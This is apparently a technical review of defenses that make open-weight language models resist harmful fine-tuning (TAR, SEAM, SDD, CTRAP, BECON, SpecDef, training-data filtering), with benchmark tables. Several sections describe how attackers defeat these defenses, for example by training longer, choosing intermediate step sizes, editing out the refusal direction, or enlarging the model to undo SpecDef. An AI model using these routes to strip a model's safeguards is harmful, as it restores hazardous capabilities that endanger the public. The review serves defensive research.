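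The team also adapted MLAC to language models and capped the loss to stop training from diverging. Attacks raised the adapted version's biosecurity accuracy from 31.2 to 50.6 percent on average, and its general accuracy was lower than TAR's.

To keep the model useful, TAR adds a retain loss to the tamper-resistance loss, with a weight on each. The retain loss combines the ordinary language-modeling loss on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's internal activity on that text and its activity before this phase began. Raising the weight on tamper resistance from 1 to 4 reduced biosecurity accuracy after attack from 39.9 to 35.2 percent, but also reduced general accuracy from 62.5 to 54.7 percent. Tamirisa and colleagues used the higher weight for their main biosecurity result.

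### What TAR achieved in its original tests

The main results are averages over the 24 or 26 attacks in each domain, most of which ran for 500 steps. General accuracy is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, excluding the subjects closest to the blocked one. The last row gives the lowest average among the four other defenses in the main comparison. In all three domains, that defense was LLMU, an unlearning method.

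| Accuracy (%) | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, undefended | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| General, TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |
| Blocked subject, undefended | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Blocked subject, TAR before attack | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| Blocked subject, TAR after attack | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Blocked subject, LLMU after attack | 61.3 | 44.3 | 41.3 |

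Biosecurity is the most informative case because the undefended model knew the most about it. The average attack left TAR about 10 points above guessing, compared with 45 points for the undefended model. The other defenses lost most of their effect. However, even before any attack, TAR's general accuracy was 12.6 points lower than the undefended model's, which is a large loss for a model valued mainly for its general ability.

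These are the developers' 2024 results, and independent tests later overturned much of them by changing details such as the random seed or the fine-tuning data. The original paper shows some signs of this sensitivity. Most of the attacks left biosecurity accuracy near 25 percent, so the average of 35.2 percent means that a few attacks recovered much more accuracy. TAR was less reliable against attacks that trained only a small added set of weights, and against some learning rates outside the range used in its training.

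The model's resistance also depended on which attacks the developers had thought of. An earlier version had not been trained against attacks that used harmless and hazardous text in separate stages, and these attacks brought its biosecurity accuracy back to 58.7 percent. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of these attacks to the training, the figure fell to 29.7 percent, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9 to 35.2 percent. A developer can therefore repair a known weakness, and the repair can help against other attacks too. But the developer has to find the weakness before release, because the repair doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded.

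Resistance lasted well beyond the 64 simulated steps. In one 1,000-step attack, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, whereas the same attack took fewer than 20 steps to bring the LLMU model's loss into the range where knowledge returns. Longer simulated attacks produced longer plateaus. But when the team repeated the 1,000-step attack five times with the training data in different orders, the loss stayed high for about 500 steps each time and then varied from run to run. The team missed this at first because a software bug made its test attacks reuse data orders from TAR's training, and it fixed the bug after outside researchers reported that the results changed with the order.

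TAR achieved a smaller gain on protecting refusals, for which it used a different loss in the outer loop. The simulated attacker fine-tuned the model on harmful answers, and the outer loop then rewarded the model if it still preferred a refusal to a harmful answer. The team tested it with five attacks, each of which trained the model for ten epochs on 541 conversations in which an assistant complied with harmful requests.

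After these attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9 percent of the time on the TAR model and 72.5 percent on the ordinary safety-trained model. Before the attacks, TAR was worse than the ordinary model, with jailbreaks succeeding 31.4 percent of the time against 14.7 percent. Its score on a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. This is a poor trade for a developer worried about both jailbreaks and fine-tuning. But the alternatives did no better against fine-tuning. A defense called representation rerouting had reduced successful jailbreaks to 1.4 percent, and after the attacks they succeeded 84.8 percent of the time.

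Tamirisa and colleagues also fine-tuned the biosecurity model on economics texts. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7 to 64.7 percent, while its biosecurity accuracy rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 percent. The model could therefore still learn at least one harmless, unrelated subject.

When TAR kept biosecurity accuracy low during an attack with hazardous data, the model's general accuracy usually ended up low too. The team considered this acceptable because it is up to the attacker to keep the model useful, but noted that an honest user whose data contained some hazardous text could end up with a damaged model. Other researchers have since designed a defense mainly to cause this kind of damage.

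### Letting the attack ruin the model

In 2023, Henderson and colleagues used "self-destructing" to describe a model that gives an attacker no advantage over random weights. In later work, the term usually means a model that loses its general ability when someone trains it on harmful data. Such a model might learn to comply with harmful requests and still be safe in practice, because it can no longer write a useful answer.

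**SEAM.** Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, build this connection into the model's gradients. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and g_b the gradient of the loss on benign data. An attacker's training step of size η moves the weights by −η·g_h. To a first approximation, this changes the benign loss by

−η · |g_h| · |g_b| · cos(g_h, g_b).

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction, in which case harmful training also improves the model on benign tasks. SEAM trains the model to bring the cosine as close to −1 as possible, where the gradients point in opposite directions and every step of harmful training makes the model worse at benign tasks.

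Doing so exactly requires second derivatives of the loss, which take too much computation for a model with billions of weights. SEAM estimates their effect by moving the weights a very small distance and recalculating the gradients. Of the other two terms in the training objective, one trains the model to refuse harmful requests. The other is an unlearning term that raises the loss on harmful answers, so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model.

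Wang and colleagues tested SEAM mainly on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The standard attack used 1,000 harmful examples and ran for 250 steps. The table gives averages over 20 runs for five step sizes. Harmfulness is a classifier's average score on a scale from 0 to 100, and ability is average accuracy on four general tests. Before the attack, ability was about 51 percent with or without SEAM.

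| Step size, relative to the smallest | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 2.5 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 4 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 5 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The SEAM model kept refusing when attacked with small steps, but large steps made it produce strings of disconnected words and reduced its accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. The coupling between gradients seems to cause this collapse. When the researchers gave the coupling term a hundredth of its usual weight, an attack with a relative step size of 5 produced a model with a harmfulness of 67.5 and an ability of 47.3.

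Their longest attacks ran for 50,000 steps at step sizes well below those in the table and also ended in collapse. A shorter run of 12,500 steps came closer to success, with a harmfulness of 9.9 and an ability of 39.2. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 and its ability above 30, so this run fell just short on harmfulness.

None of the attacks in the main comparison crossed that line, but a few in other runs did. When the attacker used categories of harm that SEAM had not trained on, the weakest attack reached a harmfulness of 11.7 and left ability at 49.7. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one attack reached a harmfulness of 17.5 and left ability at 40.4. SEAM still helped in both cases, since undefended models were far more harmful after the same attacks. But the results suggest that attackers can sometimes escape the dilemma SEAM creates,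 especially with step sizes between those too small to remove refusals and those large enough to wreck the model.

Attackers might also try to protect the model's general ability by training on benign data at the same time. Of the several versions of this that Wang and colleagues tried, the one with the most benign training left ability at 44.6 and raised harmfulness to only 9.4, compared with 65.7 for the undefended model. The model kept much of its ability and still mostly refused, so the defense did not depend entirely on the collapse of that ability.

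SEAM gave almost no protection against an attack that edits the weights directly to remove the internal direction associated with refusal. The attack succeeded 98 percent of the time on the SEAM model and 99 percent on the original. Opposed gradients can hinder an attacker only for following the harmful gradient, and this attack involves no harmful training. Further training on more varied refusals lowered the success rate to 36 percent.

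Wang and colleagues also report that a collapsed model is very hard to repair. Training one on 10,000 examples for 50 passes raised its ability score from 24.5 to at most 25.8. This is less of an obstacle when the weights are open, because an attacker who ruins one copy can go back to the original download and try a different attack.

**SDD.** Self-Degraded Defense (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary fine-tuning, with no special gradients. The researchers pair about 8,000 harmful requests with well-written answers to unrelated questions, so a request for help with cyberbullying might get a short biography of J. K. Rowling. Before fine-tuning, they use a text-similarity model to find and replace any answer that happens to be relevant.

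Chen and colleagues argue that harmful fine-tuning makes the model's previous answers less probable. If those answers were refusals, the model loses its refusals, but if they were good general-purpose writing, it should lose some of its ability to write well. The paper supports this with a theorem showing that harmful fine-tuning lowers general accuracy under some settings of a simplified model that combines useful and misleading features. The theorem doesn't prove that training on irrelevant answers puts a real language model in one of those settings.

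In tests on the Llama 2 chat model, none of the SDD model's answers received the highest harmfulness rating after fine-tuning on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. For the undefended model, the share after 100 examples was 80 percent. These figures count only answers with the worst rating, so the SDD model's answers may still have been harmful. Harmful fine-tuning also cut the SDD model's MMLU score from 47.0 to 29.3 percent, whereas harmless fine-tuning raised it slightly. SDD was less effective on a version of Llama 2 without safety training, where 18.1 percent of answers received the worst rating after 100 examples, compared with 43.3 percent without the defense.

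The largest attack used 10,000 examples, 20 times the baseline of 500, and SDD still kept the model's answers less harmful. Chen and colleagues report how much data that attack used but not how many steps it took, so it is hard to compare with the SEAM tests, which used 50,000 steps.

SDD has the odd side effect that the released model answers harmful requests with irrelevant text. The researchers made a variant that states its refusal before giving the irrelevant answer, and it resisted harmful fine-tuning about as well as the original.

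The collapse trap in *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) again uses a simulated attacker. During training, the program takes one harmful fine-tuning step on a copy of the model. It then trains the original weights so that the copy would respond to ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. The method resembles MLAC and TAR, but it aims to make the attacked copy useless at everything. The paper's tests of harmless fine-tuning cover sentiment classification, sorting news articles and school mathematics.

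A single simulated step is very short compared with an attack that can run for thousands of steps. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) attacked a CTRAP version of the Zephyr-7B model for 3,375 steps. Its harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model did not collapse, as its general accuracy fell only from 57 to 50 percent.

### The attacker inside each defense

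Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen defenses and found that nearly all their training objectives follow one of four templates, with one method combining two. Each template starts with an ordinary alignment loss L(θ), which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and does well on harmless ones, and adds what amounts to a description of the future attacker.

A robust-basin objective minimizes the worst value of L(θ + δ) that a simulated attacker can cause, plus a term for general ability. The attacker can choose a change δ in any direction, up to a limited size, to the model's weights or activations. Vaccine, for example, perturbs the activations while training the model to refuse.

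Objectives for removing harmful information have the form L(θ) − β·H(θ) + α·P(θ), where H is the loss on harmful answers and P is high when the model's internal activity on harmful text still contains usable structure. RepNoise uses this form, pushing that activity toward random noise. It protects against an attacker who relies on the representations the model had when the developer trained the defense, but an attacker can build new ones by further training.

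Look-ahead objectives have the form L(θ) + λ·R(θ′), where θ′ is the model after a simulated attack and R is a penalty. MLAC, TAR and CTRAP all use this form. MLAC and TAR penalize the attack's success, and CTRAP penalizes the model for remaining usable afterward. Each method simulated only a limited attack. MLAC's took 16 steps on data from one collection of biographies, TAR's took 64 steps at one of two or three learning rates, and CTRAP's took one step.

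SEAM and SDD use a coupling objective, L(θ) + C(θ), where C ties progress on harmful data to damage on benign data. They don't simulate an attack, so they have no fixed number of attack steps, but they still make assumptions about the attacker. SEAM measures the angle between two gradients at the developer's weights, on the developer's examples. The gradients change as soon as the attacker changes the weights, and nothing keeps them opposed after that. SDD assumes that unlearning a particular set of irrelevant answers will damage the model's writing in general.

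Zloczower and colleagues conclude that each defense protects a model only against the attacker its objective describes, and that enough training will overcome that protection. This is convincing as an argument about guarantees, since none of the methods comes with a certificate. A low value of any of these objectives means that the attacks the developer sampled did poorly, or that the gradients were opposed at one point, and neither gives a lower bound on the cost of other attacks.

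The argument is weaker as a prediction of when a defense will fail. In their developers' tests, at least, MLAC held for up to 1,000 steps after training against 16-step attacks, and TAR held for about 500 after training against 64-step attacks, so some of what was learned from short attacks evidently carried over to longer ones. Zloczower and colleagues found that harmfulness rose in all 72 of their long attacks on defended models, including those with SDD and CTRAP, but they did not test MLAC, TAR or SEAM.

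A developer could respond by simulating longer attacks, and the TAR experiments suggest that this would help, but it would be expensive. TAR's 750 rounds of 64 steps add up to 48,000 simulated training steps for each protected model. If each round lasted 3,375 steps, the length of the attack that Zloczower and colleagues used, the total would be about 2.5 million. The developer would have to run all of these steps before release, and an attacker could still train for longer than the simulated attacks, for example for 4,000 steps.

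## Slowing the attacker's training by reshaping the loss

A developer who has simulated 64-step attacks can only guess what happens at step 4,000. Optimization theory offers another approach because it relates the speed of training to the shape of the loss around the released weights. If a developer could change that shape and prove that every attack would then need at least a certain number of steps, that number would be a resistance bound. Since 2025, researchers have proved several results about training speed with this aim. None of them guarantees resistance to a determined attacker, and one shows how easily such an attacker can get around a large class of these defenses.

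### Curvature and the condition number

The loss surface is the loss pictured as the height of a landscape, where each position is one setting of the weights. Gradient descent, the simplest training method, computes the slope (the gradient) at each step and moves the weights downhill by the slope times the step size η. The curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes, limits how far the weights can safely move. On a sharply curved surface, a long step passes over the bottom of the valley and lands higher up on the other side.

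The Hessian is a table of second derivatives that describes the curvature in every direction. For a bowl-shaped loss, its largest singular value σ_max is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and its smallest, σ_min, is the curvature in the flattest. The condition number is

κ = σ_max / σ_min.

A round bowl has κ = 1, and a long, narrow valley has a large κ. Gradient descent is slow in a narrow valley because it uses the same step size in every direction. A step size above 2/σ_max makes it swing further and further between the steep walls, so the step size has to be smaller, which makes progress along the nearly flat floor slow.

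Zheng and colleagues start from a textbook result about losses that curve upward everywhere, which mathematicians call strongly convex. Let θ* be the weights at the bottom of the bowl and θₜ the weights after t steps. With a suitable fixed step size, gradient descent satisfies

|θₜ − θ*|² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t · |θ₀ − θ*|².

At κ = 10, the right-hand side shrinks by a tenth at each step and reaches 1 percent of its starting value after about 44 steps. At κ = 10,000, this takes about 46,000 steps. A developer who raises κ from 10 to 10,000 has not necessarily made the attack a thousand times longer.

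But the inequality only gives an upper limit on the remaining distance. The attacker is guaranteed to be close to the bottom after 46,000 steps and may get there much sooner. Take a model with two weights, a and b, and the loss 5,000a² + ½b². Its curvature is 10,000 in the direction of a and 1 in the direction of b, so the condition number κ is 10,000 wherever training starts. With a step size of 1/10,000, training reaches the bottom in one step from a = 1, b = 0, but from a = 0, b = 1 it needs about 23,000 steps to bring the squared distance down to 1 percent of its starting value.

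The attacker's choice of optimizer also affects how fast training goes. An optimizer that used a step size of 1/10,000 for a and 1 for b would finish in one step from any starting point. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, does something loosely similar by rescaling each weight's updates according to the recent size of its gradients. Reparameterization can also change κ without changing what the model does, which limits what a developer can certify.

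*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a large κ as necessary but not sufficient for slow training. It is necessary because a small κ guarantees that gradient descent is fast, at least on a strongly convex loss.

### Raising κ for one task only

A developer who raised κ for every task would also slow down harmless fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues worked out when a developer can raise κ for a harmful task alone. In their setting, the model multiplies each input by a square matrix θ to produce features. The attacker keeps θ fixed and trains only a linear classifier on the features, using squared-error loss. If X is the table of harmful inputs, the Hessian of the attacker's loss is θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX. The Hessian depends only on the inputs and θ, so it stays the same throughout the attack.

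θ can raise κ for the harmful task while lowering it for the ordinary task. Suppose every input has two uncorrelated features. In the harmful data, the sum of squares of the second feature is four times that of the first, and in the ordinary data the reverse is true, so both tasks start with κ = 4. If θ then doubles the second feature, its sum of squares quadruples. The ratio becomes 16 to 1 in the harmful data, giving κ = 16, and 1 to 1 in the ordinary data, giving κ = 1.

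The developer can go further and multiply the second feature by four. The harmful task then has κ = 64, and the ordinary task is back at 4. The definition of an immunized model allows no further scaling, because the ordinary task must not become harder than it was on the raw input. For the harmful task, the number of steps needed to bring the textbook bound down to 1 percent has risen from about 16 to about 290.

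If the second feature were larger in both datasets, any stretching that raised κ for the harmful task would also raise it for the ordinary one. Zheng and colleagues show that, in general, the outcome depends on the angles between the singular vectors of the two K matrices. If the vectors, ordered by singular value, line up perfectly, no θ can raise one condition number as far as possible while lowering the other. This could be a serious obstacle for language models, since texts on dangerous pathogens have a lot in common with texts on ordinary biology.

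Their training method adds two penalties to the ordinary loss, one that falls as the condition number κ rises for the harmful task and one that falls as κ drops for the ordinary task. They prove that, under mild conditions, a small enough step on either penalty moves κ in the intended direction. They also report that the method works on ResNet and ViT, deep image classifiers that the theory doesn't cover.

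Even in the linear setting, the protection is narrow. The attacker still has the raw input and can train on that instead of the features. They can also solve a linear problem with squared error exactly, without gradient descent. Harmful fine-tuning of a language model usually changes the whole network, including the part that corresponds to θ.

### Adding flat regions

Nguyen and colleagues proved a limit in the direction that a developer needs, on how much the attacker's loss can fall. Let E_T be the excess loss after T steps, meaning the loss minus its lowest possible value, and let gᵢ be the gradient after i steps. If κ is above 2 and the step size η is between 1/(κσ_max) and 2/σ_max, then

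E_T ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(3T) · E₀ − c · S,

where c = (η − 1/(κσ_max))(1 − 1/κ²), and S is the sum of (1 − 1/κ)^(3(T−1−i)) · |gᵢ|² over all i from 0 to T − 1. (The paper's formula omits the gradient at the released weights, i = 0, but the inequality can fail without it.) A similar limit holds for smaller step sizes. The excess loss therefore has to stay high if κ is large and the gradients along the attacker's path are small.

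In the two-weight example, the gradient term separates the fast start from the slow one. At a = 1, b = 0, the excess loss is 5,000 and the gradient is 10,000. The theorem's lower bound on the excess loss after one step is about −5,000, which rules nothing out, and training does finish in one step. At a = 0, b = 1, the excess loss is 0.5 and the gradient is 1. The theorem guarantees an excess loss of at least 0.49975 after one step, and the true value is 0.49990. Over a longer run, it guarantees that the attacker needs at least about 3,900 steps to reduce the excess loss to 1 percent of its starting value, while the true number is about 23,000.

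So the theorem can give a lower bound on the length of an attack, but a developer can't calculate that bound from the released model alone. The sum S includes the gradients at every set of weights the attacker will pass through. These are easy to work out in the two-weight example, but for a language model the developer would have to run the attack to find them, and a different attack would take a different path. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss and plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, and neither assumption holds for ordinary fine-tuning of a language model.

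BECON, Nguyen and colleagues' method based on this theorem, adds two terms to safety training. One term creates a plateau, a flat region of the harmful loss around the released weights. It measures how much the harmful loss falls after one step of a fixed small length ρ in the direction that lowers it fastest, and penalizes the model by that amount. This drop is roughly ρ times the size of the gradient, so reducing it flattens the surface. The term gives the most weight to harmful examples whose loss changes most in this step.

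The other term raises κ. A language model's full Hessian is far too large to calculate, so BECON splits a batch of harmful examples into groups and calculates one gradient for each. It uses the squared size of each gradient as an estimate of curvature, then trains the model to increase the largest and reduce the smallest. With a few groups, this measures only a few directions out of billions, so it is a weak indicator of σ_min. The two terms also conflict to some degree, since the plateau term pushes harmful gradients to be small and the curvature term pushes the gradient for at least one group to be large.

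A plateau also slows Adam less than it slows plain gradient descent. Suppose the attacker has to cross a plateau of width 1 with a learning rate of 0.1. If the gradient is 0.01, plain gradient descent moves 0.001 per step and needs 1,000 steps. If the developer makes the gradient a hundred times smaller, plain gradient descent needs 100,000 steps. Adam largely cancels out the overall size of the gradient, so an attacker whose Adam updates move the weights by 0.001 needs about 1,000 steps in either case. To slow that attacker, the developer has to make the plateau wider, but BECON tests flatness only over the distance ρ.

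Nguyen and colleagues tested BECON in the open-weight setting against attackers who trained only on harmful data and varied their training settings. They report that BECON made models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning while largely preserving their general ability and their capacity to learn harmless tasks.

### Making ordinary training diverge

In the February paper, Rosati and colleagues considered three ways to slow training. The first is to find a bad local minimum, where gradient descent gets stuck at a high loss. The outer loops of MLAC and TAR search for something close to this. But theory suggests that such minima are rare in deep networks and too hard to find, and some training methods add noise that helps them escape. The second is to increase the distance between the released weights and the harmful ones, but a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks.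 The remaining option was to change the curvature of the loss.

Spectral Deformation (SpecDef) raises the curvature of the loss by increasing singular values of the model's weight matrices. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the singular values are the factors by which this matrix stretches the input in different directions. SpecDef picks a few matrices, multiplies their largest singular values by a factor α, and adds a compensating layer that shrinks the result by the same factor. In exact arithmetic, the model's outputs don't change.

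The one-weight model shows why this affects training. With the weight at 1 and the attacker's target at 0, one step of size 0.1 brings the output to 0.9. If the model instead multiplies together two weights, 1,000 and 0.001, the output is still 1. But the gradient for the small weight is proportional to the large one, so the same training step changes the small weight from 0.001 to about −100. The output jumps to about −100,000, and the next step moves it much further from 0.

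With a step size of one millionth, though, the rewritten model reaches 0 almost exactly in a single step. So inflation alone only changes which step sizes work. For SpecDef to stop an attacker, α must be so large that the only stable step sizes are too small to be useful. Computers store weights with limited precision, and a small enough change disappears in rounding. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models stop learning at step sizes below about 10⁻⁶, so they suggest starting with an α of about 10⁶, although smaller values were often enough.

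The paper's main theorem on curvature shows that σ_max is at least the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix, multiplied by factors that depend on the rest of the network and on how well the matrices align. If those factors multiply to 0.01, inflating the singular value to 10⁶ guarantees a curvature of at least 10,000. The factors can be close to zero, and then the theorem guarantees little. Inflating several singular values in several layers makes a weak guarantee less likely.

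A lower limit on curvature does not by itself give a lower limit on the number of training steps. Rosati and colleagues connect the two with classical results about gradient descent and a faster method by Nesterov, in which the number of steps grows with the curvature. Like the bound with κ, those results give a number of steps that is enough, so an attacker might need fewer. Nesterov's method is the best possible of its kind because some loss surfaces slow every such method about as much, but a particular model's harmful loss need not be one of those surfaces. In October, Rosati and colleagues wrote that a certificate might require more than a measurement at release. It might also need limits on the step size and on the error of local approximations, and a way to track how the model's sensitivity to its weights changes during training.

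The evidence that SpecDef works is therefore mostly experimental. In the February paper, Rosati and colleagues inflated the top 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In one attack, they retrained a model on biosecurity after an unlearning method called ELM had suppressed its knowledge of the subject. In the other, they fine-tuned an ordinary version of the model on harmful conversations. Each run stopped when the attacker's score passed 60 percent or when the model diverged, defined as a doubling of its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text). The table gives the average number of steps and the average final score over three runs, for the smallest and largest step sizes they tried.

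| Attack and step size | No SpecDef | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, 10⁻⁶ | 120 steps, 62% | 176 steps, 42%, some diverged | 13 steps, 20%, all diverged | 10 steps, 22%, all diverged |
| Biosecurity, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 33 steps, 65% | 10 steps, 22%, all diverged | 10 steps, 19%, all diverged | 10 steps, 18%, all diverged |
| Harmful conversations, 10⁻⁶ | 293 steps, 62% | 33 steps, 67%, some diverged | 13 steps, 62%, some diverged | 10 steps, 4%, all diverged |
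| Harmful conversations, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 steps, 75% | 10 steps, 25%, some diverged | 10 steps, 16%, all diverged | 10 steps, 3%, all diverged |

With α at a million, every run diverged almost immediately, and the same happened at the three step sizes in between. Changing the step size did not defeat SpecDef, unlike the defenses that the same paper re-tested. Smaller multipliers were less reliable. In the third row, an α of 1,000 or 10,000 left the average score above 60 percent, and the runs ended after far fewer steps than without SpecDef. The researchers had expected low multipliers to speed up training somewhat, because larger gradients help an attacker as long as training remains stable.

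**GPT-OSS-20B.** On this larger OpenAI model, Rosati and colleagues used LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights. At the smallest of three step sizes, the attacker needed 580 steps to pass 60 percent on the undefended model. With α = 1,000, the runs averaged 16 steps and a final score of 67 percent, although at least one diverged. With α = 10,000, every run diverged within about ten steps at all three step sizes. A developer who chose α = 1,000 without testing it could have made the attack easier.

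The experiments also included three optimizers that estimate curvature and adjust for it. Muon did best. With α = 1,000, it took 140 steps to reach 62 percent, less than half of the 316 it took without SpecDef. With α = 100,000, all its runs diverged.

Applying SpecDef to ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B takes less than 15 seconds, whereas TAR requires 48,000 simulated training steps for each domain. Even with α set to a billion, scores on five benchmarks stayed within about one point of the original model's.

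These tests count a collapsed model as a success for the defender, which probably explains a result on the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers had first used an earlier method to erase most nudity from the model. Before any attack, a test for nudity still found 59 instances in 205 images. After an attack on the SpecDef version, it found none, so the attack apparently left the model less able to produce nudity than it was at the start.

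**Slowing only harmful training.** SpecDef has the same effect on harmless fine-tuning, because it raises the curvature regardless of the training data. A hospital adapting the model to its own records would see the same divergence as an attacker. SpecDef therefore fails the trainability condition and suits only developers who accept that nobody can fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.

Rosati and colleagues suggested that a later method might link particular kinds of data to particular singular values. In July 2026, Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues followed with *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*. In October, Rosati and colleagues grouped it with the SpecDef paper as work that changes curvature without changing the model's outputs, and whose convergence guarantees hold under specified assumptions about the attack. A finite-sample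 guarantee generally accounts for the error in estimating something from a limited number of examples, usually with a stated probability and for new data from the same source. A developer needs something like this because the curvature on a few thousand harmful texts may differ from the curvature on the attacker's texts. But such a guarantee would not by itself cover an attacker who used data from a different source or an attack outside the assumptions.

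### The cost of restoring fast training

The February paper also contains a theorem about undoing a defense like SpecDef by enlarging the model. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the defended model. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows how the defense works can reduce this value to M^(1/k), without changing the model's outputs, by making the model about k times larger. For example, if the developer has inflated the largest singular value to 10⁶, making the model about three times larger reduces it to 100, the cube root of 10⁶.

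The attacker's model grows much more slowly than the developer's multiplier. The attacker needs k = 6 to bring a value of 10¹² down to 100. Making the defense a million times stronger by one measure has only doubled the size of the attacker's model compared with the first case.

The theorem assumes a feed-forward network, in which data pass through the layers in order, and a defense that inflates the singular values of weight matrices. The focus is on weight matrices because, by a companion theorem, only they can raise the curvature without limit if the inputs are limited in size and the other parts of the network can't amplify signals much. Rosati and colleagues extend the result to common modern architectures under further technical conditions.

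They conclude that every method that tries to maximize the time needed for harmful training is open to this attack. The proof supports this for defenses based on curvature. For other defenses, they rely on an argument from earlier research, not a proof, that bad local minima and greater distance won't work. A model might also be slow to train on a dangerous subject because it never learned the basics, and reducing its singular values would not teach it the basics.

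Rosati and colleagues measured what it takes to undo SpecDef on SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million weights. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning removed the model's safeguard within ten steps. Applying SpecDef to every layer increased the model to 876 million weights. Undoing the defense then required enlarging the model by a further factor of about 4 for α = 100,000, 6 for α = 1 million and 10 for α = 10 million. The factor of 10 doesn't match the paper's count of 4.99 billion weights, which is 5.7 times the size of the defended model. Memory use also rose by a factor of 5.7, from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which an ordinary gaming computer can still handle.

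When the developer defended only one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker needed a much smaller increase in size, because a network can tolerate one or two moderately large singular values. Even with α set to a billion, biosecurity accuracy was back above 60 percent after 30 training steps.

These costs are far below the cost of training a model from scratch. Suppose a developer applies SpecDef to the hypothetical model that takes up to 1,000 steps to attack and 200,000 steps to train from random weights. If the attacker's model has grown tenfold and the cost of a step is proportional to model size, the attack costs up to as much as 10,000 steps on the original model. That is 5 percent of the cost of training from scratch, or 0.05 percent if each step of the original training used a batch a hundred times larger than the attacker's.

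The developer can't close this gap by choosing a larger α. To make the attack as expensive as starting over, even with equal batch sizes, k would have to be 200. If the attacker can train with a largest singular value of 100, the developer would need to inflate that value to 100²⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰. The 32-bit format often used to store weights only goes up to about 10³⁸, which limits k to 19. The SmolLM2 results suggest that when every layer is defended, an attacker may have to get the value down to between 5 and 18. With a target of 5, the 32-bit format allows k = 54, but the attack would still cost about a quarter as much as starting over, or 0.3 percent as much with the larger batches. A real model would probably stop working long before its singular values got near the 32-bit limit.

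The gap exists because SpecDef doesn't change the model's outputs. Everything the model learned in pretraining is still in the weights, so the attacker only has to make those weights trainable again. The compute needed for that depends on the size of the model and on α. If the developer had trained the same model on ten times as much text, training from scratch would take ten times as much compute, but undoing SpecDef would take the same amount as before.

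## Keeping harmful knowledge out of the weights

If a model never learned a subject, an attacker has to teach it that subject. The attacker needs texts that contain the knowledge and enough training for the model to absorb it, so this should take more effort than undoing SpecDef or removing a refusal. Removing a refusal from Llama-3.1-8B took only five examples.

A developer can delete texts about a dangerous subject before pretraining or try to remove the knowledge afterwards. Both approaches have lengthened attacks in tests. But a paper from October 2026 proves that recovery isn't guaranteed to be slow just because a model lacks the knowledge, and it also disputes the best-known experimental result.

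### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several language models from scratch after removing texts related to biological threats from the training data. Each model has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from ordinary web pages, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers and question-answering material. They trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model was trained on the same amount of text.

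The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from research papers that experts had selected as close to dangerous knowledge. This flags about 8.4 percent of the web documents. The second stage is a small classifier that scores the flagged documents so that harmless ones can return to the training data. The "strong" filter skips the classifier and deletes everything flagged. The "weak" filter uses the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, where it deletes about 5 percent of documents instead of 9.4 percent.

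The term list catches 98 percent of relevant documents, but in a test that included ordinary web pages, only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were relevant. The list contains terms as broad as "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses". Filtering adds less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training, even when both stages run on all the data.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with the biosecurity questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which are easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the four options together, and they compared the probability it assigns to each. Guessing scores 25 percent in this format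 too.

| Accuracy before any attack (%) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biosecurity, options scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models scored close to chance in the harder format, and their general ability hardly changed. But the unfiltered model didn't know much about biosecurity either. Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size but had far more training, scores 64.6 percent on the same multiple-choice questions. The experiment therefore shows the effect of withholding a fairly modest amount of knowledge.

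For the longest attack, the team fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers, including papers used to write the benchmark's questions. The attack went through the papers twice, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The researchers ran it four times. Two of the runs changed all the weights, and the others trained only a small set of added weights.

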